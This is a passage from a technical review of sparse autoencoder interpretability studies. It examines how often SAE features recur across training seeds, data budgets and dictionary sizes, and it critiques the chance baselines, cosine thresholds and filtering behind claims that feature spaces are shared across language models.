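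By this criterion, two SAEs with 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B share 30% of their features, and two SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M share 42%. The Llama SAEs have four times as many features and the training text is different, so the gap may not come from the models. On Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap fell when they increased the number of features or k, and rose with longer training.

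Overlap also depends on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between older ReLU SAEs, which limit activity by penalizing total activation instead of fixing k. Earlier studies had reported that over 90% of features recur between seeds on GPT-2, but they used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, gives 53% for Pythia rather than 42%. The layer, dictionary size, amount of training data and criterion all appear to be the same, and neither text explains the difference. As a reference point, the Pythia figure is therefore uncertain by about 11 percentage points.

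Paulo and Belrose also trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell as more SAEs were compared, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. That suggests some features would still lack a counterpart after many more runs, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

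### How much chance can explain

Paulo and Belrose do not report a chance baseline. Random directions reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 at this scale, so correcting for chance leaves the match rate at 30%.

A null that follows the spread of the activations could remove more matches. Suppose the activations varied equally in a few dimensions and not at all in the rest, and both dictionaries consisted of random directions within those few dimensions. The share of directions whose best match reaches 0.7 would then be as follows (calculated, not measured).

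| Dimensions that carry the variance | Random directions with a match of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 50% |
| 35 | about 12% |
| 43 | under 1% |

Learned features seem to use far more than 43 dimensions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates that the decoder directions of SAEs on GPT-2 occupy about 500 to 620 of the 768 available dimensions. Its measure is generous, and GPT-2 is a different model from Llama, but the gap between 43 and 500 is wide.

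Uneven variance is a bigger concern. If a single direction carried half of the variance, many random directions drawn with that covariance would point close to it, and therefore close to each other. About 30% of them would have a best match of at least 0.7, or about 13% under one-to-one matching. Correcting Llama's 30% match rate for a 13% chance rate would give (30 − 13)/(100 − 13), or about 20% truly matched features.

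This is probably too harsh, since learned dictionaries don't look like such a draw. In the earlier comparison, high cosines were only slightly more common among learned decoder directions than among independent normal vectors.

A fairer null would come from training two SAEs with different seeds on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, then counting their shared features. Like the real SAEs, these could adapt to the spread of the data, but they would have no other structure to find. Until someone runs this test for Llama, we can rule out random directions as an explanation for the 30%, but can only say that the spread of the activations probably doesn't explain it.

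### The choice of threshold

The cosine threshold affects the match rate much more than random directions do. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and matched each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's criterion and varied the threshold for two models. The table gives the results for 50 million activations. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token.

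| Model and SAE type | Same partner in both matchings | Both cosines above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 85% | 73% | 49% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 82% | 62% | 41% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 69% | 62% | 38% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 80% | 66% | 42% | 32% |

For Qwen3-8B with BatchTopK, 18% or 73% of the features recur, depending on the threshold. The random-direction null is almost zero at all three thresholds, so subtracting it doesn't help in choosing between these figures. The threshold can also change which features recur more often on Qwen, with BatchTopK ahead of ReLU at 0.3 but behind it at 0.7.

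At low thresholds, the chance match rate also depends more on how the activations' variance is spread across dimensions. With 65,536 features and activations that varied equally in 200 dimensions, about 40% of random directions would have a match above 0.3, but practically none would have one above 0.7. A match rate at 0.3 therefore needs a null with the same spread of variance as the activations, even where a rate at 0.7 does not.

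Agreement between the encoder and decoder matchings needs its own baseline. Ghosh and colleagues interpret high agreement as a sign that features have recognisable counterparts in another SAE before those counterparts align closely. But Paulo and Belrose start each decoder as a copy of its encoder, and two untrained SAEs initialised this way would give every feature the same partner in both matchings, even though their dictionaries are unrelated. After training, high agreement may only mean that each feature's encoder and decoder directions still resemble each other.

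One example in the study supports this doubt. Both matchings pair a feature for the word "average" with its closest counterpart in the reference SAE, a feature for mathematical formatting, but their mean cosine similarity is below 0.2.

According to the EleutherAI post, Paulo and Belrose chose a cosine cutoff of 0.7 because it excludes more than 99% of the features on which the two matchings disagree. This is a sensible way to remove bad pairs, but a small shift in the cutoff could reclassify many features, because pairs on which the matchings agree have an average cosine of 0.72.

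The choice between best match and one-to-one matching matters much less at this threshold. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same shared fraction with either rule, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a 97.8% overlap between the two sets of matches. A feature with a close counterpart is usually also that counterpart's closest feature, so few of these features share a best match.

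### More data and a shared starting point

The match rate rises with more training data. On Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues found that 2% of BatchTopK features matched the reference above 0.7 after 5 million activations, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million, so two SAEs can reconstruct activations almost equally well with largely different features.

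Some of this rise may come from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed, but they also write that they used each activation only once, in batches of 2,048. At that batch size, 5 million activations make about 2,400 batches and 500 million make about 244,000.

The SAEs may also have started from the same random weights. Of the paper's three example matched pairs, two have the same position in both dictionaries (2,782 for one pair and 1,507 for the other). Feature order is arbitrary, so if the starting weights were independent, the chance of a given pair sharing a position would be at most 1 in 16,384.

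If two SAEs start with identical weights, their baseline before training is a perfect match, so some of their later similarity may be left over from initialization. Paulo and Belrose raise this problem with another study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. They learned that its SAEs all used the same seed, and they think its positive results depend on that. The data-budget figures are therefore poor estimates of how often features recur between seeds, and are probably too high.

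### Recurrence across 96 runs

Comparing two SAEs shows whether a feature recurs in one other run, but not how often it recurs across many runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, it counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that feature's decoder vector.

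The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, so the expected match rate for a typical pair of these SAEs is also about 75%. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The study calls a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
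|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for TopK with 64 active features, the main setting, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. With either set of figures, the match rate depends on how often a feature must recur to count. In this setting, about half of the features recur almost always, three quarters recur in a typical second run, and about nine in ten recur in more than 5% of runs. Chance matches explain none of these differences.

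The table also confirms that the type of SAE affects reproducibility. ReLU SAEs are far more reproducible than TopK SAEs, but they explain less of the variance in the activations. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, sacrifice less explained variance. With 93 active features, they explain as much variance as TopK SAEs with 80 and have a third as many unstable features.

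The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia. The GPT-2 dictionaries are half as large, they take the vector passed between layers as input instead of a feed-forward output, and the test ignores encoder directions. A cross-model study should therefore measure its own same-model rate, using the same SAE type, size and matching criterion as in its cross-model comparison.

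### Small and large dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs diverge as they grow, but the GPT-2 study did not find this in every case. Increasing the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the share of unstable features from 21.9% to 8.8% on layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% on layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tested whether the features of a small SAE also appear in larger ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in every larger SAE.

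This is compatible with low overlap between large SAEs. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or just over 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. Two large SAEs could both contain all of these and still differ in most of the rest. Peng and colleagues propose that as SAEs get larger, they keep the most common features and add rarer ones. This fits the finding that rarely firing features recur less often in SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Pythia. However, some Pythia features without a counterpart fire more often than those that recur in every run.

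Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on five different collections of text and found that 26% to 59% of features recur. Directions found by principal component analysis, which follow the spread of the activations, mostly had a match rate of 0% and never exceeded 15%. This is evidence, from embedding models only, that features recur across datasets for reasons beyond the overall spread of the activations.

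### Removing a feature and its match

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests whether features matched by decoder cosine also have the same effect on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. It removes one feature from the activations at a chosen layer, runs the rest of the model and records how the output changes. It then does the same with the feature's one-to-one match from an SAE with another seed and compares the two changes:

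output error = total squared difference between the two changes / total squared size of the first change.

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which requires a cosine of at least 0.87 between the two changes.

The study trained five SAEs in each of three settings. It sampled 128 features from each SAE and compared them with their matches in the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. It also counted strong matches, defined as pairs whose encoder and decoder cosine similarities both exceed 0.7.

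| Setting | Features per SAE | Active features per token | Strong matches | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 79% | 70% |

Every pair that passed was a strong match, so a high cosine seems necessary for passing but isn't sufficient. The order of the settings fits the finding that overlap falls as more features are active, although the layer, model and dictionary size also vary.

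The permuted control paired each feature with the match of another sampled feature. None of these 4,608 pairs passed, while 54, 230 and 356 of the 512 real matches per setting passed in the three settings.

This control rules out that the test is so lenient that any two trained features pass, or that removing almost any feature changes the output in the same way. It rules out little else, because a randomly chosen partner has almost no chance of passing. The error is about 2 if the two changes are unrelated and equally large, and exactly 1 if removing the partner has no effect. A harder control would pair each feature with its second most similar partner. If many of those pairs also passed, the result would show that a neighbourhood of similar features recurs, but not that a particular feature does.

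The study also trained SAEs on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations, a kind of control that the Llama result lacks. In the two settings where the study scored this control, 1 of 5,120 pairs passed. The covariance of the activations therefore can't explain why pairs passed in the SAEs trained on real activations, but the paper gives no cosine match rate for the Gaussian SAEs.

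### Why strong matches fail

At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed the test. (These 512 are the strong matches among all 2,560 pairs in that setting, and the number is the same as in the permuted control only by coincidence.) The explanation is mostly arithmetic. At the layer where the study removes the features, the error of a pair is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations, and r is the overall strength of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. Even with the most favourable r, the error is at least 1 − c²ρ². A pair can therefore only stay within 0.25 if c × ρ is at least 0.87.

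By this functional standard, a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7 counts too many features as shared, because a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fails even if both features fire on exactly the same parts of every image. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.95 and an activation cosine of 0.90 also fails, with an error of at least 0.27. The study fitted cosine thresholds to predict which pairs pass and got 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder.

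The later layers of the model contribute little to these failures. The error at the edited layer wrongly predicted the final result for only 34 of the 2,560 pairs at layer 6. On new images, a version of the formula that ignored the decoder cosine made 33 mistakes at that layer, compared with 42 for the full formula. Differences in when and how strongly the features fire therefore appear to matter at least as much as differences in direction, although the exact contribution of each is unclear from these data.

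### No canonical features, or imperfect training

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Many of the features without a match are meaningful, and if each run finds different ones, no single run can find them all. For example, one unmatched feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted where it fires with 87% accuracy. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE responds to characters inside longer words, and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.10.

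More training doesn't remove the disagreement either. In the main GPT-2 setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* proposes that many unstable features belong to groups that each lie in a subspace of a few dimensions. Many different sets of directions describe such a subspace equally well, and each training run learns one of them. In the study, the main dimensions of the unstable features in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable features in another. This overlap needs a baseline, because any two SAEs trained on the same activations will concentrate their features where those activations vary. But a classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE worked almost as well on another, which suggests that these features occupy a distinct region.

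The study tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time, while the other 80 recurred almost always. The plane clearly lowers recurrence, but the 25% is hard to interpret. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine above 0.7 about 25% of the time, but the best match among 20 random directions would almost always exceed 0.7. The SAEs therefore can't have spread 20 independent directions over the plane, which is what the simplest version of the explanation predicts.

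The image models also provide some evidence that a feature missing from the other SAE is usually not present there in another form. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tried to reproduce each feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. In each setting, this worked for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs that weren't strong matches. A shared subspace of directions is apparently not enough to replace a feature, because the combination must also activate in the right places with the right strength.

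SAE type and training data have large effects on how reproducible features are, which suggests that part of the disagreement between SAEs comes from imperfect training and not from the model. The SAEs in the ablation study, for example, were trained on only 4,000 images, or about a million activation vectors in DINOv2.

The GPT-2 study also pooled features from many runs, built a new SAE from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. This SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. So more reproducible SAEs of similar quality exist, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. However, the brief training made some of the pooled features less reproducible, so the training objective doesn't reliably favour stable features.

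Peng and colleagues give a theoretical argument for a canonical set of features. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a fixed dictionary, and that the data contain a rich enough variety of combinations. They prove that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least 2K features for some inputs. Under these assumptions, an efficient dictionary is unique, so if two SAEs learn different features, at least one has not found it. But the proof doesn't show that real models satisfy the assumptions, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be taken as evidence against the assumptions.

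Low overlap alone doesn't show which of the two readings is correct. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features if, among other conditions, the best dictionary is unique and training finds it. When SAEs learn different features, either condition may have failed. High overlap wouldn't show which reading is correct either, because a method can be consistent without being right. For example, principal component analysis gives the same directions on every run over the same data, whether or not the model uses them as features.

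## Claims that whole feature spaces are shared across language models

Two SAEs can learn different features and still arrange them in similar ways. If two models both have features for emotions that are close together and far from their features for dates, their feature spaces are similar in that respect, even if few individual features match exactly. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of similarity. The figures below come from the 2025 revision of the paper, which has a new title.

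One of the study's main results compares Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. On a scale from 0 to 1, the matched features score 0.70 and randomly paired ones score 0.009, a gap too large to be due to chance. But random pairing is an easy baseline to beat, and the 0.70 describes only a minority of the features, because the filters removed most pairs.

### Pairing and filtering

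Lan and colleagues used existing SAEs for the vector that passes between layers. Each SAE had 32,768 features for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and 16,384 for the Gemma models. The two models in each comparison share a tokenizer, so their activations can be compared on the same tokens. The researchers ran 30,000 tokens of OpenWebText through the Pythia models and 22,500 through the Gemma models. They matched every feature in one model to the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly.

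The researchers then removed features whose five strongest activations included a line break, a space, a common punctuation mark or padding, reasoning that such features don't stand for a specific concept. They kept a pair only if its two features shared at least one of their top five tokens and had a correlation of 0.1 or more. Where several features had the same best match, they dropped the extra pairs so that only one-to-one matches remained.

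Lan and colleagues then put the decoder directions of the surviving features into two tables, one per model, with paired features in the same row. They compared the tables with two measures that don't depend on how either space is rotated, because the coordinates of two models have no fixed relation.

### SVCCA and RSA

The first measure is singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). For each model, it keeps only the few directions along which the features vary most. It then finds one direction in each reduced space such that the features' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats this with new pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, until none remain. The score is the average of these correlations. It reaches 1 if one reduced space is a stretched, rotated or skewed copy of the other.

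Researchers normally apply SVCCA to activations, with one row per input. Lan and colleagues apply it to weights, with one row per feature, so the sample size is the number of surviving feature pairs.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two features in the first model, does the same for their partners in the second, and measures how well the two lists of distances agree in rank order. Suppose both models have features for "king", "queen" and "rain". The distances from king to queen, king to rain and queen to rain are 0.8, 1.3 and 1.4 in one model, and 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 in the other. RSA is 1 because the order is the same, even though all three distances differ between the models.

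The table gives the study's main scores, with the average for random pairing in brackets where the paper reports one.

| Comparison | Pairs kept | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (layer 11) and Gemma-2-9B (layer 21) | typically 20% | 0.70 (0.009) | 0.195 (0.0004) |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | about 50% | 0.84 (0.008) | 0.25 (0.0004) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0.3 | not given |
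| Two SAE seeds on Pythia-70M, same layer | about 2% to 4% | 0.376 on average | not given |
| Two SAE seeds on a one-layer model of children's stories | most | 0.94 (0.004) | not given |

RSA scores are far above their baseline but low in absolute terms. The low scores may be due more to the measure than to the models. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma-2-2B's, most directions are almost at right angles to each other. If the vectors all have length 1, nearly all the distances between them are close to 1.41, and the order of those distances is mostly noise.

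Two models could share every meaningful relation between features and still have a low RSA. If they agree perfectly about which fraction s of all feature pairs are the closest, and on nothing else, RSA is 3s(1 − s). Agreement about the closest 1% of pairs gives only 0.03, and a score of 0.195 corresponds to agreement about the closest 7%.

### What random pairing rules out

The baseline, called the random-pairing null, shuffles the rows of one of the two tables so that each feature gets a random partner. If the real pairs score higher, the pairing must contain some information about the geometry of the two spaces.

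That conclusion is weaker than the claim that the models share a feature space, and much weaker than the claim that they share features. If two models' activations vary in the same 100 dimensions, and each model has a dictionary of 16,384 random directions in that space, the dictionaries have no features in common. But each direction in the first has a best match in the second with a cosine of about 0.4, and the positions of the paired directions along any axis also correlate at about 0.4. SVCCA would therefore be about 0.4, compared with almost 0 for random pairing.

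Random dictionaries would reach 0.70 only if the space had about 25 equal dimensions, so this exact case probably doesn't explain the Gemma result. But real activations vary far more in some dimensions than in others, which raises the score that random directions can reach along the dimensions that vary most. Repeating the whole procedure with the second model's features replaced by random directions that fire as rarely as those features do would measure this effect.

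The p-values also depend on how many random pairings the researchers drew. They drew 100 for most layer comparisons, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. For the two Gemma-2 models they drew only ten, at one layer pair, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, which isn't significant by the usual standard. The gap between 0.70 and 0.009 is so wide that more draws would almost certainly give a significant result, but ten are too few to show one.

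### One direction or many

Lan and colleagues don't state how many directions their SVCCA score averages over, but their random-pairing scores strongly suggest that it is only one. If SVCCA keeps k directions in each space and n features are paired at random, the average squared correlation is about k/(n − 1). For one set of only 24 pairs, the typical chance score would be 0.66 with ten directions and 0.29 with two. With a single direction, it would be about 0.8/√n, or 0.16. The reported random-pairing score for that set is 0.15.

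The formula for a single direction comes within 0.02 of all twelve chance scores the study reports for small sets of features. It also fits the Gemma-2 comparison better than the alternatives. The study reports a chance score of 0.009 there, and with about 3,300 pairs, one direction would give 0.014 and ten would give 0.055.

The published scores therefore look like correlations along one direction in each model. If so, the score of 0.70 means that the two models share about half of the variance (0.70² = 0.49) along one direction, in spaces with more than 2,000 dimensions. Their similarity along the other directions could be just as high or zero. Checking the study's code should show whether this inference from the baselines is correct.

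A single direction would also explain why some of the scores are erratic. Layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M score 0.03 when several features may share a partner, and 0.35 when the pairs are one-to-one. Lan and colleagues note that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of 0.03. An average over many directions should be steadier, whereas a score from one direction can drop sharply if the direction of greatest variance in one model has the second-greatest variance in the other.

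### The surviving minority

Lan and colleagues report that the filters typically leave about 20% of pairs, though their counts for individual layers are somewhat lower. Across 55 combinations of Pythia layers, between 1,880 and 7,553 of 32,768 features remain (6% to 23%), with an average of 13%. For Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the range is 8% to 28% and the average is 18%.

The SVCCA score of 0.70 covers only a fifth of the features. If the other four fifths had no agreement along the direction in question and were equally spread out, the score for the whole dictionary would be about 0.20 × 0.70, or 0.14. The true figure is presumably higher, because some discarded features have counterparts.

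The filters also raise the score, which is part of the reason for using them. In the one-layer model, removing features that respond to full stops and padding increased SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. This control shows that the punctuation features match badly. Lan and colleagues suggest that a full stop or exclamation mark carries information about the words before it, so two features can fire on the same marks for unrelated reasons. But those features are still part of the feature space, so any claim about the whole space has to cover them.

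A more serious problem is that the baseline is not filtered. Every real pair shares at least one top token because the filter requires it, while the shuffled pairs rarely do. If both models place features for "river" near other features for "river", keeping only pairs that share a top token will raise the score even if pairing by activation correlation adds nothing. The gap between 0.70 and 0.009 therefore combines the effect of the filter with any effect of the pairing.

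To separate them, the null needs to repeat every step of the analysis after swapping whole documents in one model's input. That means recomputing all the correlations, choosing new partners and applying the same filters. The pairs that survive would share a top token but have no real relation between when they fire, so their SVCCA score would show how much the shared token contributes. The study gives no chance rate for its 20% match rate, and the number of surviving pairs would provide one.

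### Features that fire once

With only 30,000 tokens, rare features can match perfectly by chance. Suppose a feature fires on exactly one token, and each of the 32,768 candidates in the other model also fires on one token, chosen at random. On average, about 1.1 candidates (32,768/30,000) fire on the same token as the feature, and each of these has a correlation of exactly 1 with it. The chance of at least one such match is 66%.

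The shared-token filter would keep these pairs as long as the top tokens come from the same sample. Both features respond only to the same single token, so it is the top token for both.

Lan and colleagues don't report how many features are this rare, but they say the Pythia-70M SAEs use 16 features per token, so the average feature fires about 15 times in 30,000 tokens. Features differ widely in how often they fire, so many must fire far less often than that. If firing rates follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 to 2 on the natural-log scale, about 5% to 15% of features fire exactly once. If the other model's SAE is similar and the features fire at random positions, roughly 90 to 770 pairs would have a correlation of 1 by chance, before the other filters are applied. An average of about 4,400 pairs survive filtering in the Pythia comparisons.

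Less extreme coincidences are more common. Two features that each fire on nine tokens with constant strength correlate at about 0.11 if they share one token, which passes the 0.1 threshold. Such a feature would have almost 90 of these partners by chance among 32,768 equally rare candidates. The threshold therefore removes few chance matches between rare features, and the shared-token filter has to remove most of them.

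Accidental pairs inflate the average activation correlation and the number of surviving pairs. They probably lower SVCCA and RSA, because features that coincide by chance are not expected to occupy corresponding places in the two spaces. The study chose the pairs without using the decoder directions, so comparing those directions is an independent check on the matches. Lan and colleagues also repeated the Pythia comparison with 90,000 tokens, which makes single-token coincidences less likely, and the scores were similar except at one outlying layer.

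### Subspaces for single concepts

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features for one concept at a time. They asked GPT-4 for lists of words related to concepts such as emotions or countries and edited the lists by hand. They then selected features with at least one of these words among their top five tokens and matched them between the models. The table shows SVCCA between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and between layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B.

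| Concept | Pythia pairs | Real / shuffled | Calibrated | Gemma pairs | Real / shuffled | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 / 0.05 | 0.53 | 228 | 0.46 / 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 / 0.07 | 0.58 | 105 | 0.54 / 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 / 0.12 | 0.30 | 51 | 0.30 / 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 / 0.14 | 0.57 | 21 | 0.39 / 0.17 | 0 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 / 0.15 | 0.22 | 36 | 0.66 / 0.15 | 0.49 |
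| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 / 0.15 | 0.71 | 35 | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.40 |

The real and shuffled scores come from the study. The calibrated scores are estimates based on Gröger and colleagues' formula, using the 5% threshold for a single correlation instead of a threshold computed from actual shuffles.

Small groups have higher chance scores because correlations between short lists vary more. The average shuffled score is about 0.05 for 228 pairs and 0.17 for 21, and the 5% threshold rises from 0.13 to 0.43. A raw score of 0.39 would therefore be strong evidence with 228 pairs, but it falls below the threshold with 21, which is why Countries in Gemma has a p-value of 0.07.

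The Gemma score for countries is too uncertain to show that the models represent countries differently from each other. If the score is a single correlation, its 95% confidence interval with 21 pairs runs from about 0 to 0.70, and the upper end is close to the 0.72 found in Pythia. Differences between the other small groups are also uncertain. For Emotions in Pythia, for example, the interval is about 0.64 to 0.92.

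Shared words may also affect the Emotions result. The 24 Emotions pairs in Pythia involve only 13 different words, most often "free" and "pain". Real pairs always share a word, while only about 10% of shuffled pairs would. Some of the 0.83 may therefore come from each model keeping its several "pain" features together, rather than from the models arranging emotions as a whole in a similar way. Keywords can also define a concept loosely, as when "free" is counted as an emotion.

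Lan and colleagues also compared each concept group with randomly selected groups of the same size. Every concept passed this second test at every layer, but the test is very easy to pass. If every feature in one Pythia dictionary had exactly one counterpart in the other, two random groups of 24 would contain an average of 0.02 matching pairs, and two random groups of 228 would still average fewer than two. The test therefore compares groups chosen for a common subject with random groups that contain almost none of each other's counterparts.

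A better comparison would draw the random group from features that already have well-correlated partners, which Lan and colleagues suggest as future work. Without it, we can't tell whether concepts such as emotions have an especially similar arrangement across models or whether any 24 well-matched features would score as high.

The RSA concept scores in Pythia range from 0.09 for Calendar to 0.76 for the names of months, with Emotions at 0.46. The shuffled averages are all 0.

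### The case for weak universality

Despite these problems, the main finding is not due to chance. In the Pythia and Gemma comparisons, almost all layer pairs that don't include the first layer score higher than random pairings on both SVCCA and RSA. The procedure does not force this result, because it pairs features using only their activations, while SVCCA and RSA use only their weights.

The scores also vary sensibly with layer depth. The middle layers of Pythia-70M are most similar to the middle layers of Pythia-160M, and its last layer is most similar to the later layers of Pythia-160M. A similar pattern appears for Gemma. Random pairing can't produce this pattern, since it scores close to zero at every layer. But a shared space without shared features could produce it, because activations at similar depths may encode similar information whatever dictionary describes them.

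Lan and colleagues claim only weak universality, in which models follow similar principles but differ in the details. They distinguish this from strong universality, in which models learn the same features and circuits. They also write that a notable fraction of features is specific to each SAE, and that SAEs can't capture the shared ones consistently.

Their tests within one model support that last point. Two sets of SAEs for Pythia-70M, trained on different text and very different amounts of it, had similar spaces at layers 1, 3 and 5 but almost no similarity at layers 2 and 4. SAEs trained on the same Pythia model with two different seeds had an average similarity of 0.376, much lower than the 0.70 between two different Gemma models. Those Pythia SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion in the main experiment, so the quality of the SAEs can affect similarity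 more than whether they describe the same model.

The paper has no score for two SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B from different seeds, so it is hard to judge the 0.70 against a ceiling. If those SAEs scored 0.72, the two Gemma-2 models would be almost as similar as two SAEs trained on the same model, but if they scored 0.95, much of the difference would come from the models.

The study also includes a control with random model weights, which belongs with the others of that kind in the next section.

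### Recalibrated claims of convergence

Similar problems affect the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a broader claim that models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even between image models and text models. Gröger and colleagues retested it on 1,024 images with matching text, using 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each pair, they took the highest similarity between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, as earlier work had done.

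They then calculated how strongly each measure correlates with the language model's capability. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure that compares the similarities between all inputs. SVCCA also lost its upward trend. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two models.

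Two kinds of chance similarity had inflated the raw scores. With d dimensions and n inputs, the CKA of two unrelated representations grows roughly as d/n, so wider models appear more alike. Deeper models also have more layer pairs to search, which raises the best match expected by chance. Width has little effect on SVCCA because it first reduces each space to a fixed number of dimensions, so the search over layers is more likely the reason that its trend disappeared.

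These results apply to SAE features only by analogy, because the rows in Lan and colleagues' tables are features, not inputs. Calibrating the Gemma-2 score against random pairings would barely change it. With about 3,300 pairs and a single direction, the 5% threshold is 0.03, and the threshold for the best of 300 layer pairs would still be only about 0.07. The calibrated score would be at least 0.68.

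The null must repeat the entire analysis, and this matters more here because shuffling the final feature pairs skips both the matching and the filtering.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues dispute how Gröger and colleagues interpret their results. They point out that nearest-neighbour overlap, unlike CKA, is local and depends only on which inputs are close, not on the actual distances. Either difference could explain the lost trend.

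To test this, they built a global measure that ignores distances. They find each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and then measure the share of links that the two trees have in common. Two unrelated trees on n inputs would share 2/n of their links on average, or 0.2% for 1,024 inputs.

After calibration, this global measure still rose with model capability, as the local one did. You and colleagues then weighted each shared link by how well the two models agree on its length:

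weight = exp(−|log of length in model A − log of length in model B| / τ),

where each model's lengths are first divided by the 90th percentile of all its distances. As they lowered τ and so demanded closer agreement, the scores fell and the trend flattened on both the local and the global measure. They conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together, but much less on how far apart they are.

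Strict settings cause some of this weakening. At τ = 1, two lengths that differ by 10% keep 91% of their weight. At the middle setting of τ = 0.01, even a 1% difference leaves only 37%, and a 10% difference leaves almost nothing, so two models with very similar geometry would score badly. The evidence that models agree on relations is therefore stronger than the evidence that they disagree on distances.

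This distinction fits the low RSA scores for SAE features. RSA uses the order of all distances, including the many that are nearly equal, so it can miss agreement about which features are close. A better test would take each matched feature's ten nearest neighbours in one model and count how many of their matches are among the ten nearest neighbours of that feature's match in the other model. With 3,000 pairs, random pairing would give an overlap of about 0.3%. Features for the same word could still produce a high score, so the test would also need a null baseline that applies the same filters.

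### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

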